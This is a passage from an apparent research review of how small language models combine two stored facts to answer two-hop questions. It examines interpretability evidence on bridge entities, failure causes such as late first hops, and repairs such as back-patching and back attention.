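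Two thirds of the way through the network, the mean $R^2$ over models and question types was above 0.5. The fit was best for calling codes in Llama-2-13B (0.86) and usually worst for Russian country names (0.22 in the same model). On average, the countries' middle-layer logits predicted the final answers better than the answers' own middle-layer logits did.

They also applied the matrices to 100 invented people with names like Willow Moore, without refitting them to the new questions. The models had no country of birth to recall for these people, but the mean $R^2$ was still above 0.3. So the link between countries and answers doesn't depend on knowing the person. A model can guess a country and then get from it to its capital in the usual way.

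These are the results for capitals:

| Model | $R^2$, real people | $R^2$, invented people | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.59 | 0.26 | −0.10 |

The last column compares the ranking of the ten most active countries with the ranking of their capitals by final logit. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same. The rankings match almost perfectly in three models but not at all in Llama-3-8B, the newest of the four.

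The fits are weaker evidence for parallel candidates than they look. If a model settled on a single country in each question, Austria and Vienna would still both have high logits in questions about Austrians and low logits in questions about Brazilians. Because the regression compares questions with each other, it would show a strong link between the two. The rank correlation has a similar problem, because Shalev and colleagues averaged the logits over many questions before comparing the orders. If the model used the top-ranked country in most questions, the second in some and the third in a few, the averaged capitals would fall into the same order. Both results are consistent with parallel candidates but don't establish them, and Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test causality directly.

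There is also some doubt about where the second hop happens. In Llama-2-13B, zeroing the vectors of all tokens except the last had little effect from layer 25 onwards, so Shalev and colleagues place the change from countries to answers at the last token. But in Gemma-3-4B-it, replacing one state with another at the last token rarely produced the new state's capital. If Llama and Mistral models work like Gemma, some of the countries at the last token may be leftover candidates for the answer rather than inputs to the second hop.

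### Answers that appear before the bridge

The facts that appear together in the middle layers may also be different steps of one chain. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Layer-Order Inversion* using MQuAKE, a set of two- to four-hop questions with every intermediate fact labelled. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B. Their main analysis kept only the questions that a model answered correctly both in full and at every single hop, which left 408 for GPT-J-6B and 1,214 for Llama3-8B.

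They used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity could be read. If a model works through the hops in order, the first bridge should appear at the subject's token before the final answer appears at the last token. The average earliest layers were:

| Hops | GPT-J-6B, first bridge at subject | GPT-J-6B, answer at last token | Llama3-8B, first bridge at subject | Llama3-8B, answer at last token |
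|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

For four-hop questions in Llama3-8B, the answer appears before the first bridge, a pattern Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. They report that it doesn't occur in two-hop questions, but this is true only of the averages. In their counts for individual questions in the same model, the answer appears first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. These counts cover only questions where both names could be read.

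The average layers for GPT-J-6B never reverse order in this comparison, but they do if both entities are read at the last token. In three-hop questions, for example, the answer appears there at layer 5.1 on average, before the first bridge at layer 9.9.

Readings from the first few layers are noisy. When a vector contains little that Patchscopes can use, the model may continue the second prompt with random text, which often names a well-known country or city. If that name happens to be the bridge or the answer, it counts as a hit. The measure uses the earliest hit, so one chance match can set the value for a question.

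To reduce the noise, Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of readings least similar in meaning to the question. This changed some results substantially. In GPT-J-6B's three-hop questions, the earliest layer for the answer at the subject's token moved from 2.6 to 6.3 when they applied the filter across the whole dataset. The four-hop inversion in Llama3-8B remained, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 with the same filter, or to 0.8 when they filtered each question separately.

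Layer 4 is also very early for the last token to contain much about the subject, since in Agarwal's one-hop prompts the last token came to represent the entity only in much later layers. The early Patchscopes result may come mostly from the wording of the question. For example, if a question asks for a country's official language, "English" is a reasonable guess before any information about the country reaches the last token. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

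They did test whether early activity near the end of the prompt affects the answer. They ran each question once normally and once with noise added to the subject's embedding, its vector before the first layer. Then they copied single activations from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J-6B, early-layer activations at the last tokens had more effect than those at the subject, especially in longer chains. In Llama3-8B, the last-token activations had much less effect than those at the subject.

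So early information at the end of the prompt can influence the answer, at least in the older and weaker model. But it matters little in Llama3-8B, even though that model has the clearest inversion in the averages. The order in which facts become readable is again a poor guide to what the model uses.

Other studies find hops that follow each other or overlap. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) tracked the bridge at the first relation's token and the answer at the second relation's token. The answer began to rise at the second token only after layer 5, which marked the transition. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) found that, in models that run the same layers several times, the representation of the next entity in a chain grew while that of the current entity was still present. Two names in one reading can therefore be two steps of the same chain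 rather than two candidates for one step.

### Broad recall followed by selection

Liu and colleagues call their explanation the recall-and-extract framework. It keeps the two stages that Geva and colleagues found for one-hop questions, early recall and later extraction, but the first stage can recall facts from several hops. At the subject's token, facts from later hops tend to appear in later layers. At the tokens that follow, the wording of the question so far can bring up likely answers directly.

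They describe the result as a sum over paths:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi)\,P(\text{answer} \mid \pi)$$

Each $\pi$ is one way of reaching the answer, $P(\pi)$ is its weight, and $P(\text{answer} \mid \pi)$ is the probability that it leads to that answer. One path goes through the bridge, hop by hop, and another recalls the answer directly. A sequence from bridge to answer is then the most probable of several paths, and a shortcut occurs when the direct path determines the answer.

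This account fits several results that a strict sequence of hops can't explain, including the mix of two-step and direct routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But it could also fit almost any order of readings. Liu and colleagues use the formula to justify their intervention's design and don't estimate the weights, so the formula is better treated as a way of describing the possibilities than as a tested model.

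### From uncertain countries to an uncertain capital

The same formula can describe several candidate bridges. If each path goes through a different country $b$, it becomes

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_b P(b)\,P(\text{answer} \mid b)$$

Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country where a composer was born, and its middle layers give Austria a weight of 0.45, Germany 0.30, Hungary 0.15 and Switzerland 0.10 (all numbers here are invented). If each country passes 90% of its weight to its capital and the rest goes to other words, Vienna ranks first with a probability of $0.45 \times 0.9 = 0.405$. If the composer was born in Austria, this is a low-confidence correct answer, and the confidence is low mainly because the weight is split among four countries.

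In this mixture, a capital can never be more probable than its country, because each capital belongs to only one of the four countries. An answer that several countries share can be more probable than any one of them. Austria and Germany both use the euro, so if the question asks for the currency, "euro" gets $(0.45 + 0.30) \times 0.9 = 0.675$. This is much higher than the probability of any capital, even though the country is just as uncertain.

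However, a transformer doesn't have to average probabilities like this. Its layers add vectors together, and the softmax turns the result into probabilities only at the end. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) similarly notes that the J-lens measures effects on the logarithms of probabilities, not on the probabilities themselves. The same small increase in the logarithm adds about four times as many percentage points to a word at 40% as to a word at 10%.

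Suppose instead that the weights $w$ enter the logits of the capitals after the later layers multiply them by a number $g$, the gain. If no other words compete, the probability of capital $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{g w_i}}{\sum_j e^{g w_j}}$$

| Country and capital | Weight in the middle | Mixture | Softmax, gain 4 | Softmax, gain 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Vienna | 0.45 | 40.5% | 48% | 77% |
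| Germany, Berlin | 0.30 | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| Hungary, Budapest | 0.15 | 13.5% | 14% | 4% |
| Switzerland, Bern | 0.10 | 9% | 12% | 2% |

Vienna's probability ranges from about 40% to 77% across the columns, even though the weights are the same in each. The gain $g$ causes this difference because the ratio of Vienna's probability to Berlin's is $e^{0.15g}$, which is 1.8 at gain 4 and 4.5 at gain 10.

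A clear middle fact can also lead to a low-confidence answer. If Austria has a weight of 0.85 and the other three countries have 0.05 each, Vienna gets only 43% at gain 1, which is less than it gets from the uncertain middle fact at gain 4. So the answer's probability alone doesn't show whether the model had settled on one country.

The gain stands for how strongly the later layers turn a country into a score for its capital. This strength can vary between questions, so no single number in a real model corresponds to the gain. Some evidence suggests that the strength matters separately from the bridge itself. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) studied two-hop questions in several languages and reports that success depends on whether certain attention heads contribute strongly enough at the answer position. One of its models has 70 billion parameters, though, so this is only indirect evidence about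 small models.

### Three meanings of "diffuse"

When a lens lists several countries, calling the middle fact "diffuse" can mean three different things, with different implications for the answer.

**The model may be uncertain between countries.** Shalev and colleagues' invented people are probably the clearest case, since the model has no fact to settle which country is right. The mixture and gain examples apply in this case, and the runner-up capitals should belong to the runner-up countries. A similar pattern appears when a model has a free choice. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes asking Claude models to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, the order of ten candidates in the J-lens usually matched their order in the output fairly well. However, the task was not a two-hop question,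 and the models were probably much larger than 8 billion parameters.

**The lens may read a clear fact poorly.** Zahedi and colleagues give an example from Gemma-3-4B-it in which the word "rural" appears in the prompt, so the fact is not in doubt. At layer 18, the J-lens reads the word's token as "countryside", "rural" and "farmland", but at layer 12 it shows only formatting tokens.

Their Dallas question shows how misleading this can be for a bridge. At the last token, the J-lens's top word is "Illinois" at layers 21 and 23, "Washington" at layer 24 and "Texas" only at layer 25. But "Illinois" is also the top word in most layers from 19 to 24 at the earlier token "state", before the model has read "Dallas". It is therefore more likely to be a generic expectation that a state's name will follow than a place the model tries before settling on Texas. The Dallas token holds Texas by then, and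 the model goes on to answer "Austin".

Some readings don't make clear whether the model has settled on one value. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently counted the characters in a line of 40, the J-lens showed "forty" together with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". The model may have kept several counts in play, or the vector for forty may just resemble those of nearby numbers.

**The model may recall related facts together because any of them could be relevant to later text.** Beethoven was born in Germany and spent most of his career in Austria, so both countries could be readable at his name even if the model isn't uncertain about where he was born. When the model processes the name in "The capital of the country where Beethoven was born is", the next words could still be "was born" or "died". The later layers would have to select Germany for "was born" and Austria for "died".

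*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) gives two reasons why a model trained to predict the next token can learn to store such facts. The first is pre-caching. Later tokens can attend to earlier ones, so training favors computations at an earlier token that only a later prediction needs. The second is circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every token, so a computation that helps at one position also runs at positions where it doesn't help. In one toy task that needed two attention steps, models could not learn the solution when the researchers blocked pre-caching during training.

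It is less clear how much small language models prepare for later text. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found little of this preparation, which it calls pre-caching, in GPT-2 and more in larger models. Its explanation for the small models is that the features most useful for the next token are often useful later as well. The amount of information about later tokens also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the computation before an output mainly encoded the next few tokens when models generated text from an artificial grammar, but encoded much more about later tokens when they had to find a path. A token's vector can hold several related facts without the model having low confidence in any of them.

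A better measurement would look for specific rival bridges and compare them with a control. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that yield to a majority, looks in the same vector for both the agent's original bridge and the one its peers supplied. It counts a bridge as readable if one of its tokens is among the lens's top 100, out of a vocabulary of roughly 128,000 to 262,000. It then subtracts the rate for an unrelated control bridge, which would remove much of the generic effect behind a word like "Illinois".

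Researchers would still have to intervene to find out whether a model uses several bridges. In the composer example, they could remove Germany from the subject's vector and leave Austria in place. If Germany was a real candidate for the country of birth, Berlin should lose probability and Vienna should gain some. If Germany was only a misreading, or a related fact that the later layers ignore for this question, the probabilities of both capitals should hardly change. The swaps in Gemma-3-4B-it replaced the correct state or country, so they don't show what the runners-up contribute.

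## Why does a model that knows both facts often fail to combine them?

A model can store both facts needed for the Pelé question and still answer it wrongly. It may identify Brazil too late in its layers to look up the capital. It may find both Brazil and Brasília but give Brazil the higher score. Or its later layers may have learned to look up the capital only from the word "Brazil", not from an internal vector that represents Brazil. The best-controlled evidence supports the last explanation, but it comes from a tiny model trained on artificial data. How much each cause matters in ordinary small models is unclear.

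### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues introduced a measure of this failure in 2023, which they called the compositionality gap. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer the two underlying questions, as Balesni, Korbak and Evans explain in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024):

$$\text{gap} = \frac{N(\text{both single hops right, two-hop question wrong})}{N(\text{both single hops right})}$$

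Suppose a model knows both facts for 60 out of 100 questions and answers 24 of those 60 correctly. It gets the other 36 wrong, so its gap is 36/60, or 60%. The remaining 40 questions don't count, because the model doesn't know both facts.

Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on invented facts about fictional people, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked two-hop questions about real attributes of the language, such as who created it. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, but it answered only about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly when it had to answer directly. If all these correct answers came from questions where it knew both facts, it combined them in about 0.20/0.65 = 31% of such cases and failed to in the other 69%. This is an estimate from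 averages, not a figure they report.

The gap is also large in much bigger models. *Bridge Routing Heads* tested Llama 3.1 70B on 10,059 English questions for which the model knew both facts. The set excluded questions that the model could still answer with the subject or the first relation removed, since it might be using a shortcut. Llama answered 6,521 of the 10,059 questions incorrectly, a gap of 65%. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the gap was 59% (2,401 of 4,101).

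The gap depends heavily on the questions. Gemma-3-4B-it answered 54% of its U.S. capital questions correctly, so its gap on those was probably below 46%. Those questions were about well-known places, and some correct answers may have come from shortcuts.

### Does the first hop finish too late?

Biran and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models often fail because they complete the first hop too late. Suppose a model can look up a country's capital only in layers 5 to 15 (these numbers are invented). If the vector at "Pelé" encodes Brazil by layer 8, the model can still look up Brasília. If it encodes Brazil only at layer 17, the model has already passed the layers that hold the second fact and can't return to them.

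To test this, they compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions where it knew both facts but failed. (They chose the two groups to be of similar size, so their counts don't give a compositionality gap.) Using Patchscopes, they looked for the first layer at which they could read the bridge entity at the subject's last token, and the first layer at which they could read the answer at the last token of the prompt. These are the averages for the three smallest models, each of which has 32 layers:

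| Model | Bridge, question answered correctly | Bridge, question failed | Answer, question answered correctly | Answer, question failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |

In all three models, the answer appears well after the bridge, as expected if the hops run in order. But only Llama 3 8B shows a clear delay in the first hop when it fails. In Llama 2 7B the delay is 0.2 layers, and in Pythia 6.9B the bridge appears slightly earlier when the model fails.

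A missing first hop doesn't usually explain the failure. In Llama 3 8B, Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity at the subject's token in 46% of the questions the model answered correctly and the same share of those it got wrong.

They also found signs that information leaves the subject's token too early when the model fails. In Llama 3 8B, critical information first reached the last token at layer 10.2 on average in successes and at layer 7.5 in failures, several layers before the bridge appeared at the subject's token. However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the rule for detecting critical information was looser for failures. The main test blocked attention from the subject's token to the last token. For correct answers, a block counted only if it made the answer wrong, but for wrong answers any change in the text counted, which makes early detection more likely.

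Another of their results is harder to explain by timing. They could still read the correct answer at the last token in 40% of the failed questions for Llama 3 8B, 47% for Llama 2 7B and 65% for Pythia 6.9B. Some of these readings will be chance matches, but if a good share are genuine, the models often find the right answer and then give a different one.

### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues test the timing account most directly with back-patching. They run a prompt, copy one token's vector from a later layer, and run the prompt again with that vector inserted at the same token in an earlier layer. For example, the vector at "Pelé" from layer 17 could go back into layer 5. The layers that hold facts about countries then run again, this time on a vector that already encodes Brazil. The method adds no weights and doesn't require the experimenter to know the bridge.

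| Model | Failures repaired, subject's token | Failures repaired, last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |

These figures show what back-patching could achieve if someone knew in advance which layers to choose. Biran and colleagues count a failure as repaired if patching between any pair of layers produces the right answer, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs to try. They also report that 100% of the originally correct answers stayed correct, but by the same rule, an answer counts as staying correct if at least one pair preserves it.

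With that many attempts, some repairs are probably luck. Any disturbance can tip a model towards an answer that was already a close second, even without giving it a useful second pass. Inserting vectors from unrelated questions would show how often this happens.

In the Llama models, back-patching worked better at the last token than at the subject's token. In Llama 2 13B, the successful patches at the last token mostly went from upper layers, where the second hop is normally under way, to lower ones. A late first hop at the subject's token is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. In many failures, something also seems to go wrong at the last token.

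### When the bridge outscores the answer

A model that fails to combine two facts may answer with the bridge instead. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, studied prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". The correct answer is Leopold, and the bridge is Maria, Mozart's mother. Another tempting answer is Constanze, Mozart's own wife. On 568 such questions about people, Llama-2-7B gave the correct answer in 52.3% of cases, the bridge in 42.4%, and the equivalent of Constanze in 5.3%, so almost nine in ten errors named the bridge. Gemma-3-4B-it made the same kind of mistake when it answered "Florida" to the question about Tampa.

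Yu and colleagues explain the failure by what happens at the word "mother". The vectors there are the same in "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's mother's spouse is", because the prompts differ only after that word. In both prompts, the upper layers at "mother" build up a signal for Maria. This helps the model answer the shorter prompt correctly, but Maria is the wrong answer to the longer one.

They developed a method called logit flow to trace its effect. It estimates how much individual neurons, at each layer and token, raise the log probability of the model's prediction, either directly or by activating later neurons. When Llama-2-7B answered with the bridge, the first relation ("mother") had much more influence than when it answered correctly.

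Yu and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B stores the general attributes of an entity in roughly layers 7 to 20, and the knowledge that combines those attributes with a relation in layers 20 to 31. In the failures, the model does not extract the information at "mother" until layer 28, so only the last few layers can use it to get from Maria and "spouse" to Leopold. Those layers do raise Leopold's score, but the same information raises Maria's score more.

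Suppose, for illustration, that Leopold has a logit of 3.0 and Maria has 2.5 before this late step. If the step adds 0.5 to Leopold and 1.5 to Maria, the model answers Maria by 4.0 to 3.5, even though Leopold's logit also rose. If it adds only 0.9 to Maria, the model answers Leopold by 3.5 to 3.4. If this account is right, some correct answers will have a logit only slightly higher than the bridge's.

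In both accounts, information about the bridge arrives late. Biran and colleagues suggest that the upper layers may not contain the second fact, while Yu and colleagues find that these layers contain it and use it, but too weakly. Word order may also matter. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", both relations come before the subject, so the subject's vector can already reflect that the question is about a spouse. In Yu and colleagues' prompts, the second relation comes after the subject and the first relation, so their vectors can't reflect it.

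### What back attention gains

Yu and colleagues' remedy is back attention, which lets a lower layer read vectors from higher layers. The model first processes the prompt normally and keeps the vectors of every token and layer. An added attention step then compares the vectors at a low layer, $h_s$, with the vectors from higher layers, $h_t$:

$$B = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{h_s W^Q_B\,(h_t W^K_B)^\top}{\sqrt{d'}}\right) h_t W^V_B W^O_B$$

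The matrices $W_B$ are new weights learned in training, and $d'$ is a scaling constant. The model adds $B$ to the input of the low layer and runs the later layers again. Back-patching copies a single vector to the same token, but back attention learns which vectors to use and can take them from other tokens. On the Mozart question, it mainly took the vectors at "mother" from layers 27 to 30 and passed them to the last token at layer 6.

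Yu and colleagues added this step to five models and tested them on 3,484 questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset. The results for the four models of up to 8 billion parameters were:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy with back attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.5% | 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.8% | 40.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.5% | 47.8% |

The gains are large, but they overstate the benefit of reading from higher layers. The models in the second column were fine-tuned, unlike those in the first. Fine-tuning could also teach a model what form the answer should take, or that the bridge is never the right answer. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same training.

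Among tiny models trained from scratch to add two or three numbers, a one-layer model reached 83.8% accuracy, a one-layer model with back attention 93.8%, and an ordinary two-layer model 92.5%. So letting information go back can make up for a missing layer, at least in arithmetic. In a full-size model, the extra pass raises computation per token to about 1.8 times the normal amount.

### Heads that carry the bridge to the answer

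Even if a model identifies the bridge early enough, that information must still reach the end of the prompt to affect the answer. *Bridge Routing Heads* looked for attention heads that carry it there in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, using questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

The researchers estimated how important each head was for three kinds of prompt. One asked for the bridge (FH, first hop), one asked the full question (TH, two-hop), and one named the bridge and asked for the answer (SH, second hop). They combined the importance scores as

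$$\text{score}(h) = z(I_{FH}) + z(I_{TH}) - z(I_{SH})$$

where $z$ puts the three kinds of prompt on the same scale. A head gets a high score if it matters when the model has to work out the bridge but matters less when the prompt supplies it. In practice, the middle term almost determined the ranking (rank correlation 0.96), so the score may pick out heads that matter for two-hop questions in general. They then kept the heads that scored highly in all five languages and whose removal made the correct answer less likely. This left 70 of Llama's 5,120 heads and 42 of Qwen's, which they call general bridge routing heads. Other heads were specific to one language.

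Correct answers depend heavily on the general heads. In Llama, replacing these heads' outputs with average values raised the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer by 1.7 to 2.1 in the four languages other than English. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads from the same layers raised it by at most about 0.05. For Korean questions, replacing the general heads' outputs lowered the geometric mean probability of the correct answer from about 49% to 6%.

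The researchers also doubled the output of the general heads on questions that a model had answered correctly in English but not in another language. This corrected 37 to 52% of the failures in Llama and 12 to 35% in Qwen. Doubling the output of random heads corrected about 10% in Llama and 5% in Qwen. They conclude that some failures come from weak routing rather than missing knowledge.

These failures were probably easier to correct than most. In Korean, Llama failed 4,639 questions despite knowing both facts, and it answered only 519 of them (11%) correctly in English. When the researchers tested all failures in a language, they amplified the language-specific heads instead, which corrected only 5 to 10% of failures in Llama and 8 to 17% in Qwen.

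The failures are also hard to explain by a weak signal, because the outputs of the general heads were within about 1% of the same size in failures and successes. Doubling them may help because it overcomes a competing signal, such as the one for Maria in the Mozart example. The heads might also send the right amount of information in a slightly wrong direction. The study does not establish either explanation.

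The results seem to conflict with those for Gemma-3-4B-it, where the state was readable at the last token but swapping it there rarely produced the new state's capital. This may be because the heads carry more than the bridge's identity. If the model has already looked up the capital at the subject's token, the same heads could bring the capital to the end of the prompt. The study used Patchscopes to check for the bridge only in the layers that contain language-specific heads, so it doesn't show what the general heads carry.

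Differences in depth may also contribute. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and its bridge routing heads are concentrated in layers 14 to 38, which leaves more than half the network for a second lookup. In Gemma-3-4B-it, the state typically did not become readable at the last token until layer 23 of 34. But this explanation fits Qwen less well, because its heads peak at layers 47 to 57 of 80.

### Facts that the later layers can't look up

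The second lookup could fail even if the bridge arrives in time and nothing competes with it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* studied this in an 8-layer GPT-2-style model, small enough for the researchers to control everything it learned. They trained it from scratch on 2,000 made-up entities, each with 20 facts of the form "entity, relation, entity". The model saw all 40,000 facts individually, along with 273,600 two-hop questions and their answers. The researchers reserved 5% of the facts, which the model learned as single facts but never saw as part of a two-hop question.

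They then tested it on new two-hop questions:

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | 100% | 100% |
| Reserved | Used in two-hop training | Over 80% | 97% |
| Used in two-hop training | Reserved | Near 0% | 97% |
| Reserved | Reserved | Near 0% | 84% |

The ordinary model failed whenever the second fact was reserved, although it could recall that fact when asked directly. It failed much less often when only the first fact was reserved.

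The model often fails because its upper layers do different jobs in single-hop and two-hop questions. In a single-hop question, the lower layers look up the answer and the upper layers only turn it into an output token. A reserved fact therefore becomes available only in the lower layers. In a two-hop question, the lower layers look up the first fact, so the upper layers have to look up the second, which they have never learned.

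An attention experiment supports this. The researchers blocked the token for the second relation from attending to the token that carried the entity it applied to. Doing this in layers 6 to 8 barely affected single-hop questions but reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero. Two-hop questions therefore need a lookup in the upper layers that training on single facts doesn't develop.

The researchers also trained the upper layers on the reserved facts, supplying each entity and relation as an internal vector instead of a token. Accuracy on the questions the model had been failing improved substantially, even though this training included no new two-hop questions. This is strong evidence that the model had failed because its upper layers lacked the second fact.

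The looped model instead solves the problem by running the same four layers twice, so a fact stored once is available for both hops. This also forces the model to represent an entity in the same way in both passes. The cosine similarity between the vector for a bridge entity at layer 5 and the vector for the same entity as an input at layer 1 was nearly zero (−0.003) in the ordinary model, but 0.81 in the looped model.

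The size of the improvement is uncertain because an appendix gives the looped model about 60% on the last row of the table instead of 84%. Looping also helped with natural-language facts, not just artificial symbols. A looped Llama-style model trained on natural-language facts reached 74% when only the second fact was reserved and 62% when both were.

Ordinary language models are trained on more varied text. It mentions that Brasília is the capital of Brazil in many different contexts, and some of these will have helped the upper layers learn the fact. This explanation is therefore more plausible for obscure facts than for famous ones.

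### Invented facts in pretrained models

Balesni and colleagues taught pretrained models facts that could not have occurred in their earlier training. In one chain of facts, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They created 693 such chains and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on both facts of every chain, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 chains, the training also included the two-hop question. They tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243.

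All four models scored at chance when they had to answer directly. They could recall the individual facts and could usually combine them when allowed to write out the middle step.

Storing the facts in the wrong layers doesn't seem to be the only problem. Balesni and colleagues reason that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the first would come before the second about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50% if order were the only obstacle. To test this, they trained layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, but the model still failed to combine them. Encouraging it to represent the bridge (the entity that links the two facts) at layer 10 also failed, because what it learned about the bridges in training didn't carry over to new ones.

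One possible explanation is that the model represents the bridge entity, which links the two facts, in two incompatible ways. When it learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce a vector that makes "Hay" the output. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns a lookup that starts from "Hay" as an input. To answer where Russ's spouse was born, the model has to use the output of the first lookup as the input to the second. Storing the second fact in a later layer doesn't help if the lookup there still requires a different kind of vector from the one the first lookup produces.

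Balesni and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis. It would predict the near-zero similarity between internal and input vectors in the 8-layer model, and the looped model improved when these vectors became similar. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a different and much smaller model.

The results with invented people and real programming languages are more puzzling, because the model answered about 20% of the questions correctly. If fine-tuned facts were unusable in two-hop questions, it should have failed there too. This surprised Balesni and colleagues, who left the explanation to future work.

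The results from the 8-layer model suggest an answer. In the successful experiment, the first fact was always invented (Nadia's favourite language) and the second was real (the creator of Scala), so the model's upper layers could have learned the second fact during pretraining. In the failed experiment, the second fact was also new, and the model had seen it only on its own. These cases resemble the second and fourth rows of the table above.

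This comparison is an inference from two very different studies, but if it holds, a model should usually fail to combine a real first fact with an invented second one. Researchers could test this by teaching a model an invented national pastry for Brazil, then asking for the national pastry of the country where Pelé was born. Balesni and colleagues tested real and invented facts together only in the other order, with the invented fact first.

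Models also scored above zero when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. But a model can then learn a direct link from Russ to Showing, so it may have succeeded without combining the facts.

### The cost of storing each fact twice

If the lower and upper layers both need a copy of each fact, two-hop recall takes extra capacity, which matters most for small models. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, from the research group EleutherAI, measured how the amount of two-hop data a transformer can learn grows with its size. The results support the idea that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once if it writes out the middle step.

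Storing every fact twice can still take fewer entries than memorising every two-hop answer. In the 8-layer model, each of the 40,000 facts leads to an entity with 20 further facts, which makes about 800,000 possible two-hop questions. Two copies of the facts take 80,000 entries, while memorising all the answers would take ten times as many. But if the training data contained only 20,000 two-hop questions, memorising those answers would take fewer entries than a second copy of the facts, so training would do little to favour the general method.

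The EleutherAI study also reports that, with certain datasets, very small models get trapped memorising each two-hop answer separately, even though they would perform better if they learned to combine facts. A possible reason is that memorising an answer helps immediately, while a second copy of the facts helps only once the model has also learned how to look them up.

The larger 8-layer model went through a similar phase, first memorising the two-hop questions in its training data. At that stage, the answer became probable before the bridge had clearly formed. The model started to answer new questions only after much more training. The researchers gave it 7.2 two-hop questions for each fact that wasn't reserved, a ratio they took from earlier work. Balesni and colleagues used only one two-hop question for every two facts in the demonstrated chains, and they acknowledge that this may have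 been too few to teach the skill.

The backup sets of layers that Hochman and colleagues found were usually deeper in the network, so ordinary small models may already have usable copies of many facts in their later layers. It is unknown whether models use these backups for second hops.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Most of these explanations are compatible. Suppose a model stores the identity of Maria's husband mainly in its lower layers but doesn't identify Maria until a late layer. Its upper layers then add little to Leopold's score, so Maria scores higher. Back-patching, back attention and looping would all help in this case, because each sends a vector from a late layer through the lookup in earlier layers. Their success therefore doesn't show which problem came first.

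The explanations do make different predictions about which questions should fail and what should repair them:

| Explanation | Failures should depend mainly on | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The first hop finishes late | How early the model recalls the first fact | Moving the bridge to an earlier layer |
| The bridge outscores the answer | How strongly the model promotes the bridge as an answer | Weakening the bridge as a candidate answer |
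| The later layers lack the second fact | The second fact | Teaching those layers the fact |
| The bridge has the wrong form for a lookup | How much its internal vector resembles its input vector | Converting it to the input form |

One test would be to ask the model, for each of many Brazilians, to name the capital of the country where they were born. If the later layers lack the fact that Brasília is Brazil's capital, the model should fail for nearly all of them, including Pelé, unless it has memorised a shortcut. If the first hop is too slow, the model should do better on people whose birthplace it recalls early. Researchers could look for this pattern in the answers without examining the model's layers.

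Some existing results count against the stricter versions of these explanations. Back-patching at the subject's token repaired 39% of Llama 3 8B's failures, but it should rarely work if early layers could never use an internal vector for the bridge as an input. Some of these repairs could be cases where disturbing the model produced the right answer by luck. Putting the facts in the right layers didn't help Balesni and colleagues' model, although it should have if the bridge arriving too late were the only problem. That test is not decisive either, because training the layers separately also made the model worse at recalling single facts.

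For well-known facts such as capitals, competition from the bridge seems a more likely cause of failure than a missing second fact. When Patel and colleagues strengthened the representation of the state or country in Gemma-2-2B, the correct capital became more probable even on questions the model had failed, so the model must have had some way to get from the state or country to its capital. For obscure second facts, which may have appeared only a few times in training, a missing copy in the later layers is a more plausible cause.

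## When does a model get the right answer without combining the facts?

A model can name the capital of a person's country of birth without knowing where the person was born. It may have memorised a link between the person and the capital, guessed the country from the person's name, or picked a capital that appears often in text. When researchers filter out questions that can be answered in these ways, success rates fall sharply. The best models still do well when the intermediate answer is a country, but that result comes mostly from questions about national anthems and country codes, not capitals.
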